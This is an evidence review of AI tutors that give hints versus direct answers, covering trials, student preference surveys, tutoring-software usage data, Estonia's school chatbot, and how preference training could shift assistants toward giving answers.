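| Trial | Did the AI give answers? | Comparison group | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | No | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| NUMI, mastery rule | No | The same software without the tutor | About +3 points on one question |
| Maryland | Yes, in most courses | Courses without the assistant | −0.37 SD (same course) or −0.29 SD (all courses) |
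| LearnLM, supervised | No | Written hints or human tutors | +10 or +5.5 points on one question |

The trials show what hint-based tutors have achieved in practice compared with whatever students had instead, but not whether withholding answers was the cause. None of the four teams compared a tutor that withheld answers with the same tutor giving them. The Maryland trial, in which the tutor gave answers, also differed from the others in its students' age, the subjects, the measure of learning and how few students used the AI, so any difference in scores can't be attributed to giving answers alone.

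NUMI comes closest to comparing hints with answers, because students without the tutor could read a worked solution after a mistake. But students with the tutor spent longer on each question and got help that responded to what they had typed. Either difference could have raised their scores even if the tutor had ended every conversation by giving the answer. The Socratic tutor in Asher and colleagues' experiment gave the answer after six unsuccessful replies.

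How conversations start may matter at least as much as whether the tutor gives answers. On Eedi, a wrong answer took the student straight into a chat, while in the Khanmigo trial the median student sent no message after five out of every six mistakes. Oreopoulos and Low point out that earlier trials of AI tutors with larger gains also tended to measure what happened once a conversation was under way, or had someone start it for the student. In one of these trials, students at 11 schools in Ghana used Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in two school sessions a week and gained about 0.36 SD.

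The University of Maryland could test the effect of withholding answers directly, because its assistant can run in either mode. The researchers could randomly assign one mode to each course section and give every student the same closed-book exam, graded by the same people. They would first have to get far more than 15% of students to use the assistant, perhaps by building it into required exercises.

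## What learners say they prefer

Survey results differ widely on whether students want answers or hints. In one survey from March 2026, 68% of programming students preferred direct help from an AI. In another from April 2026, only 3% of mathematics students wanted a tutor to supply the correct answer when they were stuck. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked. Even a clear preference wouldn't show which design teaches more, because students in two classroom experiments preferred the method that taught them less.

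### Who wanted answers and who wanted hints

*Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 90 students and 50 educators, most of them in the United States. More than half of the students had been programming for six months or less. Asked to choose between direct solutions and indirect help, such as hints or a step-by-step plan, 68% of the students preferred direct solutions, while 62% of the educators preferred indirect help. The samples are small, but the gap between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

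The 3% figure comes from *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 330 students in grades 7 to 11 at three public schools in China. Teachers passed on the invitations, and the students answered anonymously. They chose from a list and also wrote down what an AI tutor should never do. More than half (54.9%) wrote that it should never give the answer directly.

A larger American survey, reported in *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning* (Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar, 2026), produced a result between these two. Just before an extra-credit lesson on waves, it asked 1,191 university students how they wanted the lesson's chatbot to behave. The table shows the choices each survey offered students.

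| Survey | Option | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Direct solutions | 68% |
| | Indirect help, such as hints or a plan | 32% |
| Li and colleagues | "Give me some hints so I can continue thinking" | 65.6% |
| | More time to think | 17.5% |
| | A question about what the student didn't understand | 13.9% |
| | The correct answer | 3.0% |
| Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar | Guidance first, then direct answers "if I get stuck for a while" | 52% |
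| | Direct answers | 39.6% |
| | Hints and guiding questions only | 7.6% |

Two small design studies support the Chinese result. *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (2026) describes a workshop in which 22 students designed an AI study partner. They wanted it to spot errors and give hints, and would not accept one that gave answers immediately. One student said that if it just gives you the answer, "everyone gets dumber – stupider than an elephant."

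The other study, *Towards SocratiCode* (Lucas, Bihani and colleagues, 2026), describes a programming tutor that was revised over four weeks in response to learners' comments. The only two learners, both high-school interns on the research team, asked for hints before solutions and for several attempts at each problem. Their comments are useful for designing a tutor but can't show how common their preference is.

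### How the question shapes the answer

The physics survey shows how much the results depend on the options offered. About 60% of students wanted guidance first, and about 92% wanted to be able to get a direct answer at some point. It would be accurate to report either figure. Without the combined option, the 52% who chose it would have had to choose between guidance and direct answers, and the share choosing direct answers could have been anywhere from 40% to 92%.

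When Li and colleagues asked the Chinese students about a tutor that could detect when they were stuck, 52.4% wanted small hints first and then stronger help as needed. This doesn't necessarily conflict with their objection to giving the answer "directly," which may mean giving it immediately rather than giving it at all.

The options also differed in how flattering they were to choose. In the Chinese survey, the hint option included a good reason to choose it, "so I can continue thinking." In the physics survey, students who wanted direct answers had to agree that they wanted them "rather than guiding me to figure them out on my own." That wording probably discouraged some students, yet 40% still chose the option.

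The 68% figure also calls for caution because students who prefer "direct" help don't necessarily want the whole solution. When Ma and colleagues asked students for the most help an assistant in a course should give, the most common choice was a step-by-step plan. Students also rated asking the AI to write code as the least valuable kind of request for learning. Many apparently wanted quick, concrete help but recognized that a finished program would teach them little.

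Few students in any of these surveys wanted a tutor that mainly asks questions. The programming students rated example code as the most helpful form of indirect help, followed by a step-by-step plan and code with blanks to fill in. Hints ranked lower, and Socratic questions were one of the two least popular forms. The educators also showed little enthusiasm for Socratic questions, although most of them favored indirect help. In the survey from China, only 13.9% wanted the tutor to ask what they hadn't understood, and only 7.6% of the physics students wanted guidance that never ended in an answer. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which students gave a Socratic assistant with full context the lowest rating for help in completing the task. The surveys therefore give much clearer support for hints than for Socratic tutoring.

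### Setting and social pressure

Students may also have had different situations in mind. A beginning programmer can be stuck on one error as a deadline approaches, and Ma and colleagues suggest that beginners prefer direct help because they need to make progress. The Chinese students were thinking about learning mathematics. The physics students were about to study a topic their course didn't cover, for credit that didn't depend on their answers, so some had little reason to want a slower lesson. The surveys also differ in students' age, subject and country, so it's impossible to tell how much each difference matters.

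Some students probably gave the answer they thought they should give. Teenagers often hear that copying answers is cheating, and asking them what a tutor should *never* do encourages them to state a rule. Anonymity keeps teachers from judging individual students, but students may still describe themselves as they would like to be. The two interns had even more reason to say what the researchers hoped to hear, because they gave the researchers feedback every day. The students may still have been sincere, since a student can believe that tutors shouldn't give answers and still ask for one late at night. Most of the adults who had an unrestricted assistant in the fraction experiment said they had mainly used it for answers.

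Educators may also want answers when the work is their own. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) describes instructors who used two chatbots to improve their teaching, a Socratic one and a "narrative" one that gave long explanations. One instructor who found the Socratic version frustrating said, "I just want it to give me the solution." Students and educators may therefore have differed in the programming survey partly because the students would have to do the thinking.

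The chatbot an instructor preferred was also the one they thought had taught them more in only 39% of cases. Asking the same people which chatbot they prefer and which taught them more can therefore produce different answers, and the second question still measures only perceived learning.

### Physics students who learned more and felt they had learned less

The best-known evidence that students can misjudge how much they have learned comes from a study of classroom teaching without AI. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared lectures with active classes in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided 149 students into two groups. One group had an active class on static equilibrium while the other had a lecture, and the groups swapped for the next class, on fluids.

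Both classes used the same handouts and example problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students listened and filled in the solution. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and offering help. The instructor then gave them the same full solution.

At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class." Then they took a 12-question multiple-choice test. After the active classes, they scored 0.46 SD higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. They were also less keen to have all their physics classes taught that way.

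Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for learning. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, but this is weaker evidence because students who feel a class went well are likely to praise the instructor.

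Kirk Johnson et al. (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, start from the fact that learners usually can't see how much they are learning while they study. They have to judge by how studying feels, and may take hard work as a sign that it is going badly. If this applies to AI tutors, a student who struggles through five hints might feel less successful than one who reads a clear solution, even after learning more.

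But students don't always react to effort this way. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial in which students also tried both methods, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that students this advanced may be better at judging their own learning. In the Harvard study, feelings of learning matched test scores more closely among students who knew more physics beforehand, which gives this explanation some support. But the adults Asher and colleagues taught were beginners at the task, and they still found Socratic tutoring less draining than explanations, even though it was slower.

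The Harvard pattern also appears outside experiments, in a milder form. According to *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This is a correlation, and most students in both kinds of class were satisfied.

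Attitudes can also change. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester explaining why active classes can feel worse than they are. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved significantly, and 75% said the talk had helped. Some might have changed their minds after a semester of experience even without the talk. Still, a hint-based tutor could give a similar short explanation before the first exercise.

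In the Harvard experiment, students in both kinds of class received the full solution, but only one kind had them try the problem first. The experiment therefore didn't compare hints with answers, and is closer to a comparison between an assistant that answers immediately and one that asks for an attempt before answering.

### A chatbot or a notebook

The second classroom experiment did involve AI. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026) worked with 405 students aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England and analyzed the results of 344. Students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each of two short history passages, one about apartheid in South Africa and one about the Cuban Missile Crisis.

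Every student studied one of the passages with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and could explain words, answer questions and summarize the text. For the other passage, one group took notes without the chatbot, and a second group both took notes and used the chatbot. Three days later, the students took a surprise test.

| Average test score | Group 1: chatbot | Group 1: notes | Group 2: chatbot | Group 2: chatbot and notes |
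|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Remembering facts (out of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

In the first group, students scored about 22% higher on comprehension and on remembering facts after taking notes than after using the chatbot. But 42.0% preferred the chatbot and 26.9% preferred notes, while the rest had no preference or weren't sure. According to the paper's abstract, "most" students preferred the chatbot, which is true only of those who stated a preference. Students also enjoyed the chatbot more, by 0.68 points on a five-point scale, and rated it 0.41 points more helpful for understanding and learning the text.

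In the second group, the more popular method also had the higher scores. Students scored about 8% higher on the same two measures when they combined the chatbot with notes, although the evidence for this gain is much weaker and free recall didn't improve. About half (50.5%) preferred the combination, and 16.2% preferred the chatbot alone. The most common reason for preferring the chatbot alone was that it did the work for them.

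Combining the chatbot with note-taking may have helped less than note-taking alone because many students let the chatbot write their notes. Among students who had both, about a quarter produced notes that mostly repeated the chatbot's wording. They chose, or at least accepted, a way of taking notes that removed much of the effort.

This experiment didn't compare hints with answers either, because students had no exercise for the chatbot to solve and none used a hint-based tutor. No group only read the passages, so the scores can't show whether the chatbot did harm or was just less useful than taking notes. The test covered only the passages, so students got no credit for what they learned by asking about other things, such as Nelson Mandela's life.

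### What a rating measures

Students in a study by Kreijkes and colleagues found the chatbot more enjoyable and more helpful than taking notes, but they thought they had performed the task equally well with each.

Ratings are more trustworthy as descriptions of the session itself. Students said that using the chatbot took less effort than taking notes, and they are in a good position to judge that. If they call a tutor slow or confusing, its designers should take that seriously, because these are problems even when the tutor teaches well.

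What learners say they prefer also depends on whether they have tried the alternative. For *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor*, Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026) gave beginners in a Python course a hint-based tutor for four weeks and then surveyed 39 of them. The students saw it as a support that encouraged them to engage with the work rather than copy solutions, but they had no answer-giving version to compare it with. In the English schools, students compared two activities they had just tried, and the chatbot's appeal depended on the other activity. They enjoyed it more than notes but no more than the chatbot and notes together.

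Students can rate a tutor higher out of politeness, especially when the people asking built it or teach at the same university. This affects a single score more than a comparison, because if the same researchers offer two tutors and students are equally polite about both, the difference between the ratings is still informative.

Novelty can raise or lower ratings. When the English students tried the chatbot in 2024, only about 15% of them often used one to study a text, while about half often took notes, so some of their enjoyment may have come from doing something new. An unfamiliar method can get a low rating because students haven't learned to use it yet, as may have happened with the Socratic tutor that Brender and colleagues tested and with the fully active classes at Harvard. Only repeated ratings over weeks or months can show whether an opinion lasts.

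In both classroom experiments, students gave their opinions before they had test scores, the information they would most need to judge a method. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend giving an exam early in a course so that students can see what they have learned. When they showed the results to the 17 students they interviewed, 14 said seeing them would affect how they studied.

Asking only after the test would create another problem, because a student with a bad mark might blame the tutor for a hard exam. Researchers could ask the same students before the test and again after they have seen their scores with each tool. Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar did something similar, but without test scores. They asked the physics students which chatbot behavior they preferred before the lesson and again at the end, but their paper analyzes only the first set of answers.

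Even a careful rating doesn't show what a student will do when the tutor becomes annoying. Cooper (2025) notes in *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* that there is little research on how much frustration students will accept from a study mode, or on how to keep them from switching to a more accommodating chatbot.

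## What learners choose and keep using

Students can say in a survey that they want hints and still take the answer when it is one click away. Records from tutoring software show that many students do this, and that the software's design affects how often. There is much less evidence on whether learners would leave a hint-based tutor for an assistant that gives answers. The reports on learning with ChatGPT that OpenAI published in March and August 2026 don't give the number of people who turn study mode on or off.

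### Clicking through to the last hint

Tutoring programs offered hints long before chatbots existed. In many of them, a student who is stuck on a step can press a button for a hint and press it again for a more specific one. For 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, the first hint might point to the bracket, the second might advise multiplying both terms inside it by 3, and the last would give 3x − 12. Designers include this final *bottom-out hint* so that nobody stays stuck, but it also lets students use the program as an answer-giving assistant by pressing the button until the answer appears.

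*The Help Tutor* (Roll, Aleven and McLaren) cites a 2006 study of a geometry tutor in which 30% of students' actions were repeated hint requests, made too fast for the students to have read the hints. Other students avoid hints that would help them. The paper lists some of the beliefs behind this, such as that only weak people ask for help and that making an error is better than asking for a hint.

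Ryan Baker and colleagues introduced the term *gaming the system* in 2004 for getting through exercises by exploiting the software, whether by clicking through hints or guessing rapidly, instead of thinking about the material. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had already noticed the behavior in the 1970s, when some students copied the correct answer from a program's feedback and skipped the rest. Students who game more tend to learn less and get lower grades, though some may already have been struggling or bored.

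Gaming depends heavily on the software. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which features of the program, such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints, accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming. That was more than five times as much as students' own traits, such as interest in mathematics. Students who can't understand an abstract hint have good reason to ask for another.

A student can treat a bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, as a worked example and stop to figure out why it is right. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) used the timing of students' actions to identify this kind of use, and found that students who did more of it learned more. This is a correlation, but it suggests that what students do after seeing an answer matters, as well as whether they asked for it.

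### Students who thought aloud while gaming

To learn what students think when they game a tutor, Zhang and colleagues had ten university students think aloud while using StoichTutor, a program that teaches how to calculate amounts of substances in chemistry. The researchers divided the records into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 (33%) involved gaming. The students were paid to take part, and a researcher prompted them to keep talking, so a homework deadline can't explain why they gamed so often.

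The students were still paying attention when they were gaming. They spoke an average of 105 words per clip when gaming and 74 when not, although the difference shrinks to about 18% after adjusting for how talkative each student was. They also read out or restated information from the program in 46% of the gaming clips and 24% of the others. One student read a hint about where a number should go, said "I'll just put 3204 here," and typed it in.

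Zhang and colleagues conclude that students who game a tutor still put in effort, but aim it at finishing the exercise. That is plausible, though some of the extra talk may be students reading hints aloud, since repeated hint requests were one of the signs the researchers used to identify gaming. Their finding that students planned less while gaming is weaker. Students talked about a plan in 21% of gaming clips and 27% of the others (about 8 and 21 clips), so the difference could easily be due to chance. They report an extremely small margin of error for it, which isn't believable with so few clips.

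### Asking a Socratic tutor for the next step

A chatbot that withholds answers has no bottom-out hint, but students can keep asking it what to do next. *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (Hashmi and Rebello, 2026) examines how often students did this in a mechanics course at Purdue University. It analyzes 2,874 messages from 240 students, most of whom were working out how high an ice skater must start on a ramp to make it around a vertical loop. The students worked in small groups and got extra credit for using the tutor.

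A language model labeled each message, and the researchers merged similar labels into 357 categories. The most common were writing an energy equation (8.3% of messages) and asking for the next step (4.4%). Hashmi and Rebello call requests for the next step the most striking feature of their results, because the tutor's questions were supposed to get students to find that step themselves.

But the ranking makes these requests look more common than they were. The categories split students' work on the problem into many small pieces, such as "Velocity Solving" and "Computing Heights," while most requests for the next step fell into one category. Eleven of the 20 largest categories involve writing equations, doing algebra or reporting results, and they make up 26% of all messages, compared with 9% for the four in which students asked for direction. One of those four is asking which physical principle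 applies, a sensible question to ask a tutor.

Students sent this tutor about three messages containing work for every one asking for direction. Some of that work may have come from other members of the group or from another chatbot. The message counts don't show whether students who asked for the next step got it, or whether students would have used the tutor without the extra credit.

### Cheaper help in a logic puzzle

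The physics records can't show how students would have behaved if help had been easier to get. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested this by varying what participants had to give up to get help. They recruited American adults with college degrees through Prolific and analyzed results from 124 of them. In each puzzle, participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then had a 20-minute session in which some could get help, then solved more puzzles alone.

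The "AI" was a button that always revealed the correct position of one object, chosen at random. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in the middle session, and each request cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Someone who solved a puzzle by revealing five objects, which determines the position of the sixth, would keep half a point at the lower price and a tenth of a point at the higher one.

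The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two prices or to a group without AI.

| Measure | No AI | Higher price | Lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | – | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Later time per puzzle, without AI | 92 seconds | 87 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Improvement, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |

People asked for help twice as often when it was cheaper, and the lower-price group improved less than the group without AI, but both differences pass only a lenient statistical test. The clearest result is that people who had cheap help were later about 20 seconds slower per puzzle than people who had none, though just as accurate. Cheap help therefore seems to have reduced the speed they gained from practice.

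Wu and colleagues also compared participants who chose to ask for help with those who didn't. Those who asked went on to place 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for the others. Asking for help may have reduced their practice, or people who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often.

The same caution applies to the researchers' main explanation, that improvement depends on how long people think before asking for help. People who spent a larger share of the middle session working without help improved more, while the number of requests was unrelated to improvement once the researchers accounted for initial ability. This fits the findings on bottom-out hints. But people who work longer before asking may also be more determined, and determined people might improve more with any tool.

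Of the 82 people who could get help, 33 never pressed the button, even though it revealed part of the answer for less than three cents.

### OpenAI's figures on study mode

In the puzzle experiment, learners lost points for using help. ChatGPT doesn't penalize answers more than hints, and a student can switch between them mid-conversation. When OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025, parents could not lock it on, as BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* (2025) pointed out. OpenAI's records could therefore show how often students give up on hints. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning* reported at the time that the company aimed to publish usage data in the coming months.

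*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports early results from a randomized trial of study mode. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, using either one of two versions of study mode or ordinary websites without AI. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had shortened some students' study time.

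OpenAI says that some students used study mode more than others during the 40-minute sessions, but doesn't say how many used it briefly or not at all. The trial also had no group with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether students who had both would have kept using study mode, or whether doing so would have helped them learn more.

OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (August 2026) covers ordinary use. During the school year, Americans send ChatGPT as many as 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework. The report also counts up to 70 million conversations a week in which people of all ages tested themselves. Of these conversations, 58% included the learner's own attempt and 51% included a request for practice.

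OpenAI identified the conversations behind those percentages by looking for signs such as repeated attempts and requests for practice, so they were bound to contain a lot of both. The percentages therefore don't describe homework conversations in general. OpenAI acknowledges that its broader analysis can't yet separate productive practice from looking for quick answers, and the report has no figures for study mode.

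*OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of a later OpenAI report, describes a European survey by the think tank ThinkYoung of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten countries. Of these students, 79% said they had used AI for homework. Among those whose teachers gave no guidance on using AI, 36% said they had it do the assignment for them, compared with 18% of those whose teachers gave some. Some students may not have wanted to admit this. The gap doesn't prove that guidance works, since teachers who give it may differ in other ways.

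The experiments in Turkey, Munich and Switzerland don't fill the gap left by the usage figures, because they assigned each student a single tool and nobody chose between hints and answers. The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that gave learners equally easy access to both for several weeks and recorded which they opened and when they switched.

### Estonia's school app

Estonia is a good place to look for such evidence because it has put a hint-based chatbot into schools across the country. Its three-year program, AI Leap, began in September 2025. The students' app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities. The app doesn't give direct answers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

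ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that, before the launch, students didn't want to use the app. One possible reason is the lack of answers. Another, suggested by the headline, is that teenagers may be wary of a chatbot the government helped make.

Most of the published figures since then describe access. Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reported that the app had reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. In May 2026, about half of the 20,000 students at these schools were using it, according to Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026). The other half weren't due to join until that summer, so this doesn't mean they had rejected it. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* says that ChatGPT Edu "reaches" more than 20,000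 Estonian students, which could include students who never open their accounts.

Teachers do not always take up AI tools they can get for free. Every upper secondary teacher could have free premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts from August 2025, but only 59% had activated them by December and 71% by March, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. These accounts had no special restriction on giving answers.

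The ratings Park reports are the clearest sign of whether people approved. The students' app, ITI, averaged 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction and had a *net promoter score* of −27.5. This score is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who would be unlikely to recommend it, so critics outnumbered fans. Only 182 people gave ratings, and some or all of them may have been teachers, because Park reports the figures alongside a survey of teachers. The ratings also don't show whether people disliked the hints or something else about the app.

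*Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in Estonia's newspaper for teachers, Õpetajate Leht, cites a study in which 90% of upper secondary students had already used AI for learning by early 2024. Most of them would have known where to find a chatbot that gives answers instead of hints. But the article's own interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools in early 2026 found that people at some schools didn't even know how to create an account, so some students never got far enough to compare the two.

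OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford are following nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. They plan to use software that sorts conversations by signs of learning and tracks whether students persist with difficult problems. If the researchers also report how often students open the app and when they stop using it, the study could provide much of the missing evidence on continued use. In November 2026, before the results were available, Eurydice, the European network for information on education systems, announced that the program under study, AI Leap, was expanding across general and vocational education.

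### What low use can mean

Even good usage figures would not show on their own why students leave study mode off. If only a tenth of students turned it on in a given week, dislike of hints would probably be part of the reason, but some students might not need help that week, or might get it from a friend. Others might forget that the mode exists, since it does nothing until they turn it on.

Low use also occurs with tools that give answers. Most students at the University of Maryland ignored the course assistant, and in the puzzle experiment, 40% of the people who could pay a few cents for part of the answer never did. Low use of a hint-based tutor may therefore be a problem common to optional tools, and removing the guardrail might not attract many more users.

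Making a tutor easier to reach doesn't always get students to use it more. When Khan Academy began opening Khanmigo's chat automatically, students wrote to it about as often as before. This suggests that they hadn't just forgotten to click the icon. They may have disliked hints, or they may not have been interested in help of any kind.

High use can be just as misleading. In an older tutoring program, a student who clicks through every hint to reach the answer looks like its most enthusiastic user. Message counts are also higher for hint-based tutors, as they were in Turkey.

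What students do after leaving a tutor is more informative than how long they stay. A student who switches off ChatGPT's study mode and immediately asks for the answer to the same exercise has probably had enough of hints, while one who then solves the next exercise alone may have gotten all the help they needed. OpenAI can see a student ask for the answer in ChatGPT, but if the student pastes the exercise into another company's chatbot, OpenAI can see only that the conversation ended.

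## What the evidence implies for assistants trained on user preferences

Companies use people's opinions to train assistants as well as to evaluate them. If people prefer a finished solution to a hint, preference training makes the model more likely to give answers, even if learners would later score higher with hints. This effect can be strong, and it reverses if the people comparing the replies prefer hints.

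### From comparisons to replies

Preference training usually starts with people, or a language model in their place, comparing two replies to the same message. Developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which scores each reply. They then train the assistant to produce higher-scoring replies, but penalize it for drifting too far from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the assistant could learn strange replies that score well but that nobody would like.

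The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for ranking things by pairwise comparison. If an answer has score A and a hint has score H, the chance that someone prefers the answer is:

exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(H))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as the answer's lead grows.

A second formula describes the assistant after training. If training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, it multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(score / β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With only two possible replies, this means:

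new odds of an answer = starting odds × exp((A − H) / β)

Suppose people choose between a full solution to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and a question about what the student has tried, and they pick the solution 68% of the time. The gap between the two responses' scores would then be ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75. The comparison is hypothetical, but the 68% comes from Ma and colleagues' survey of programming students.

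If the assistant originally gave answers and hints equally often, a penalty weight of 0.5 raises the odds of an answer to about 4.5 to 1, so 82% of its replies are answers. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are almost 1,900 to 1, and more than 99.9% are answers. Both weights are realistic. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1 and described 0.5 as common. It used direct preference optimization, which has the same kind of penalty but no separate reward model.

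The table repeats the calculation for other levels of preference, again starting from even odds.

| Comparisons won by the answer | Answers after training, weight 0.5 | Answers after training, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 68% | 82% | Over 99.9% |

With a weight of 1, the assistant would give answers exactly as often as people preferred them. Any lower weight would exaggerate the majority's preference for answers. At 0.1, the assistant would almost never give hints, even though people preferred them in almost a third of the comparisons. If those preferences came from a minority of students who always want hints, those students would almost always get answers too.

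Real training is messier than this. Developers usually stop before the model reaches the ideal balance, and there are many possible replies between a small hint and a full solution. The reward model also takes the conversation as input, so it can learn to score hints higher when a student has asked for one. The percentages show how training can turn a modest preference into nearly uniform behavior, but these complications mean they are not forecasts.

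### When people would prefer the hint

If people prefer hints, as in the first two rows of the table, the same training on user preferences produces a hint-based tutor, and nobody has to write a guardrail. Learners' ratings in Turkey and in Asher and colleagues' experiment suggest that this could happen.

Neither result would carry over easily to a general chatbot, because neither experiment gave people a reliable answer on request. A company that has people compare replies from a current model would be giving them a correct solution immediately, and hints are likely to do worst in that situation.

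People's preferences may also depend on whether they compare single replies or whole conversations. After one reply, a student given the solution has a finished exercise, while a student given a hint still has work to do. Asher and colleagues' participants rated Socratic tutoring after a whole session, by which time they had fixed most of their mistakes. The same person might prefer the answer when comparing first replies and the hints when comparing finished conversations. Developers could easily check this by collecting both kinds of comparison from the same people.

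### Assistants that give more help than students ask for

It seems easier for current assistants to show students a solution than to leave them something to work out. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with simulated users who brought the same tasks but wanted different kinds of help. In mathematics, three of the six simulated students wanted hints so they could try a problem themselves, and the other three wanted to see a demonstration first.

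A language model read each conversation and judged whether the tutor gave the kind of help the student asked for, giving half credit when it partly did. The tutors averaged 86.6 out of 100 with students who wanted demonstrations and 75.3 with students who wanted hints. All 20 models scored higher with the students who wanted demonstrations. The gap was still 11.3 points when Deng and colleagues counted only problems on which the tutor reached the correct conclusion with all six students, so mathematical mistakes don't explain it.

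In one example, two students reached the correct sum, but only one got the kind of help they wanted. That student had asked for a demonstration, got one, and then applied the method. The other had asked for hints but got the whole setup for the sum and only had to evaluate it.

Hints are harder to get right than demonstrations, which may explain part of the gap. A demonstration mainly has to be clear and complete, while a hint can fail by giving away too much or too little. The simulated students also differed in more than the kind of help they wanted, and real students might judge the conversations more or less harshly than the model did.

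Teo and colleagues measured a similar tendency by comparing models with people on 30 brain teasers. The models stepped in 94% of the time, on average about a quarter of the way through the student's reasoning. People stepped in 74% of the time, about three quarters of the way through. The models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their messages, compared with 5.4% for people. They narrowed the problem until the solution was close in 45.1% of messages, compared with 29.7% for people. People sometimes told the student only that an idea was right or wrong, but the models never did.

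Neither study shows that preference training caused this behavior, because neither compared a model before and after that training. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, which rewards the models for solving the problem. A model may also help too early because it can't tell whether the student will succeed. When Teo and colleagues showed the models the student's whole attempt and whether the answer was right, the models stepped in on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved. But the people in the main comparison faced the same uncertainty and still waited longer.

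The most direct test would be to pair the same simulated students with one model at several stages of its training. If the model started doing the students' work for them only after preference training, that would be good evidence that preference training was the cause. A company could run this test easily, since it has the earlier versions of its models.

### Teachers as judges

If learners' preferences lead an assistant to give answers, developers could train it on teachers' preferences instead. Google did something similar with an early version of its LearnLM models, described in *LearnLM* (2024). Each training conversation began with instructions about how to teach, such as "do not reveal the answer." People then labeled how well the model's replies followed those instructions, and Google used the labels to train a reward model. This method worked much better than only training the model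 to imitate examples of good tutoring.

To test LearnLM, education experts played learners in 49 scenarios and talked to LearnLM and another model. Other experts then read the conversations and preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model LearnLM was built from. The experts who had played learners also preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either of the other two.

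Experts who watched LearnLM tutor judged it more favorably than experts who played the learner. Differences between the people in each group may explain some of this, though their qualifications were similar. Some comments from those playing learners suggest another reason. One called LearnLM "a bit patronizing," and another found it "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed one. Others praised it for making them work through the steps. Real students might have been even less patient, since they care more than education experts do about finishing their homework.

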